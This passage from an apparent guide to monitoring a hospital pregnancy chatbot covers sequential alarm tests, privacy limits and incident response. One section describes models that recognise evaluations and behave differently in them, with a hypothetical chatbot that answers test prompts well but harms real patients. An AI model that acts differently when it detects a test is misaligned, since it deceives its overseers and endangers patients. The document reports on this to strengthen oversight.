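The score is the likelihood ratio for a rate of 0.4% against a rate of 0.1%. The hospital raises an alarm if the score reaches 20. If the true rate is 0.1% or lower, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1 in 20, however often the hospital checks the score and however long it keeps monitoring.

Suppose there are two, one and three harmful conversations in the first three weeks. The score is about 3.6 after the first week, 3.2 after the second and 46 after the third, so the alarm goes off in week three. If the true rate is 0.4% from the start, this test takes just under four weeks on average to raise an alarm, compared with about three for the simple weekly rule. The extra delay seems acceptable given how many fewer false alarms the test raises.

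The test is slower if the chatbot starts well and gets worse later, because the score shrinks during the good weeks. After 20 typical weeks at 0.1%, a jump to 0.4% would take about 16 more weeks to detect. A CUSUM chart, a method from factory quality control, fixes this by resetting the score to 1 whenever it is below 1 at the end of a week. The hospital then needs a higher threshold, because each reset gives the score another chance to cause a false alarm. With a threshold of 260, false alarms would be at least 260 weeks (five years) apart on average, and the chart would detect a rise to 0.4% within about six weeks on average.

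These calculations assume a random sample of unrelated conversations. Flagged conversations aren't a random sample, so they can't be included in the score without weights. If one patient has ten conversations about the same drug, it is safer to include only one.

### When a model recognises a test

Some models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested, and a larger dataset doesn't fix this. Suppose a chatbot recognises 90% of test prompts and answers those perfectly, but gives harmful answers to 1% of all other prompts, in testing or in use. The measured harm rate will be about 0.1%, whether the test has 1,000 prompts or a million.

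Tests can be very easy for a model to recognise. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether records of its own work came from a test or from real use. It classed at least 98.9% of the records from several conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. It relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. A model that can recognise a test could behave differently in one, though the ability doesn't prove that it does.

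Checking a model's written reasoning for signs that it recognizes it is being evaluated is only a partial check. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model was aware at significant rates that it was being evaluated, but didn't always state this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists such awareness among the limitations of the company's alignment tests, which check whether the model behaves as intended.

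Samples from real use help because they contain no test for the system to detect. They come too late to protect the first patients, though, so the hospital could begin with a small trial in which a pharmacist reads every answer before the patient does. Simulations based on earlier conversations can provide some of the same evidence before anyone uses the new version.

### Privacy and other practical limits

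Real conversations about pregnancy are among the most private records a chatbot can hold. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for NIST based on three workshops and 87 papers, lists privacy risk as a barrier to monitoring. Removing names may not be enough, because times and details of activity can still identify someone. The law may also forbid a company from sharing logs without users' consent.

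Asking for consent protects patients but can bias the sample. Suppose 70% of patients let the team read their conversations, and the harm rate is 0.1% for them but 0.3% for the rest, who tend to ask about more sensitive subjects. The sample would show a rate of 0.1%, while the overall rate is 0.16%. Williams and colleagues had a similar limitation. They used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve models, and they left out business customers and conversations with attached files. The team should report how many conversations its rules exclude and, if it can avoid having anyone read the excluded conversations, compare their topics with those of the included ones.

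Rao and colleagues also say that human reviewers may not keep up as a system gains users, and that developers often don't know how their models are being used unless the organisations that deploy them share that information. One workshop participant said that recording uncertainty in monitoring results was "extremely important" but ignored. NIST still lists how often to monitor and how to combine automated checks with human ones as open questions.

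Another participant said it was unclear what would happen after monitoring found an anomaly. The hospital should settle this before deployment, including who can switch the chatbot off. When an alarm goes off, someone should first read the harmful conversations, then check whether the chatbot, the judge or the mix of patients has changed. If the alarm is real, the hospital can send the affected questions to a pharmacist while the developer works on a fix. The medical team can then write new templates about the same danger, without patient details, and put some in the practice set and others in the next hidden set.
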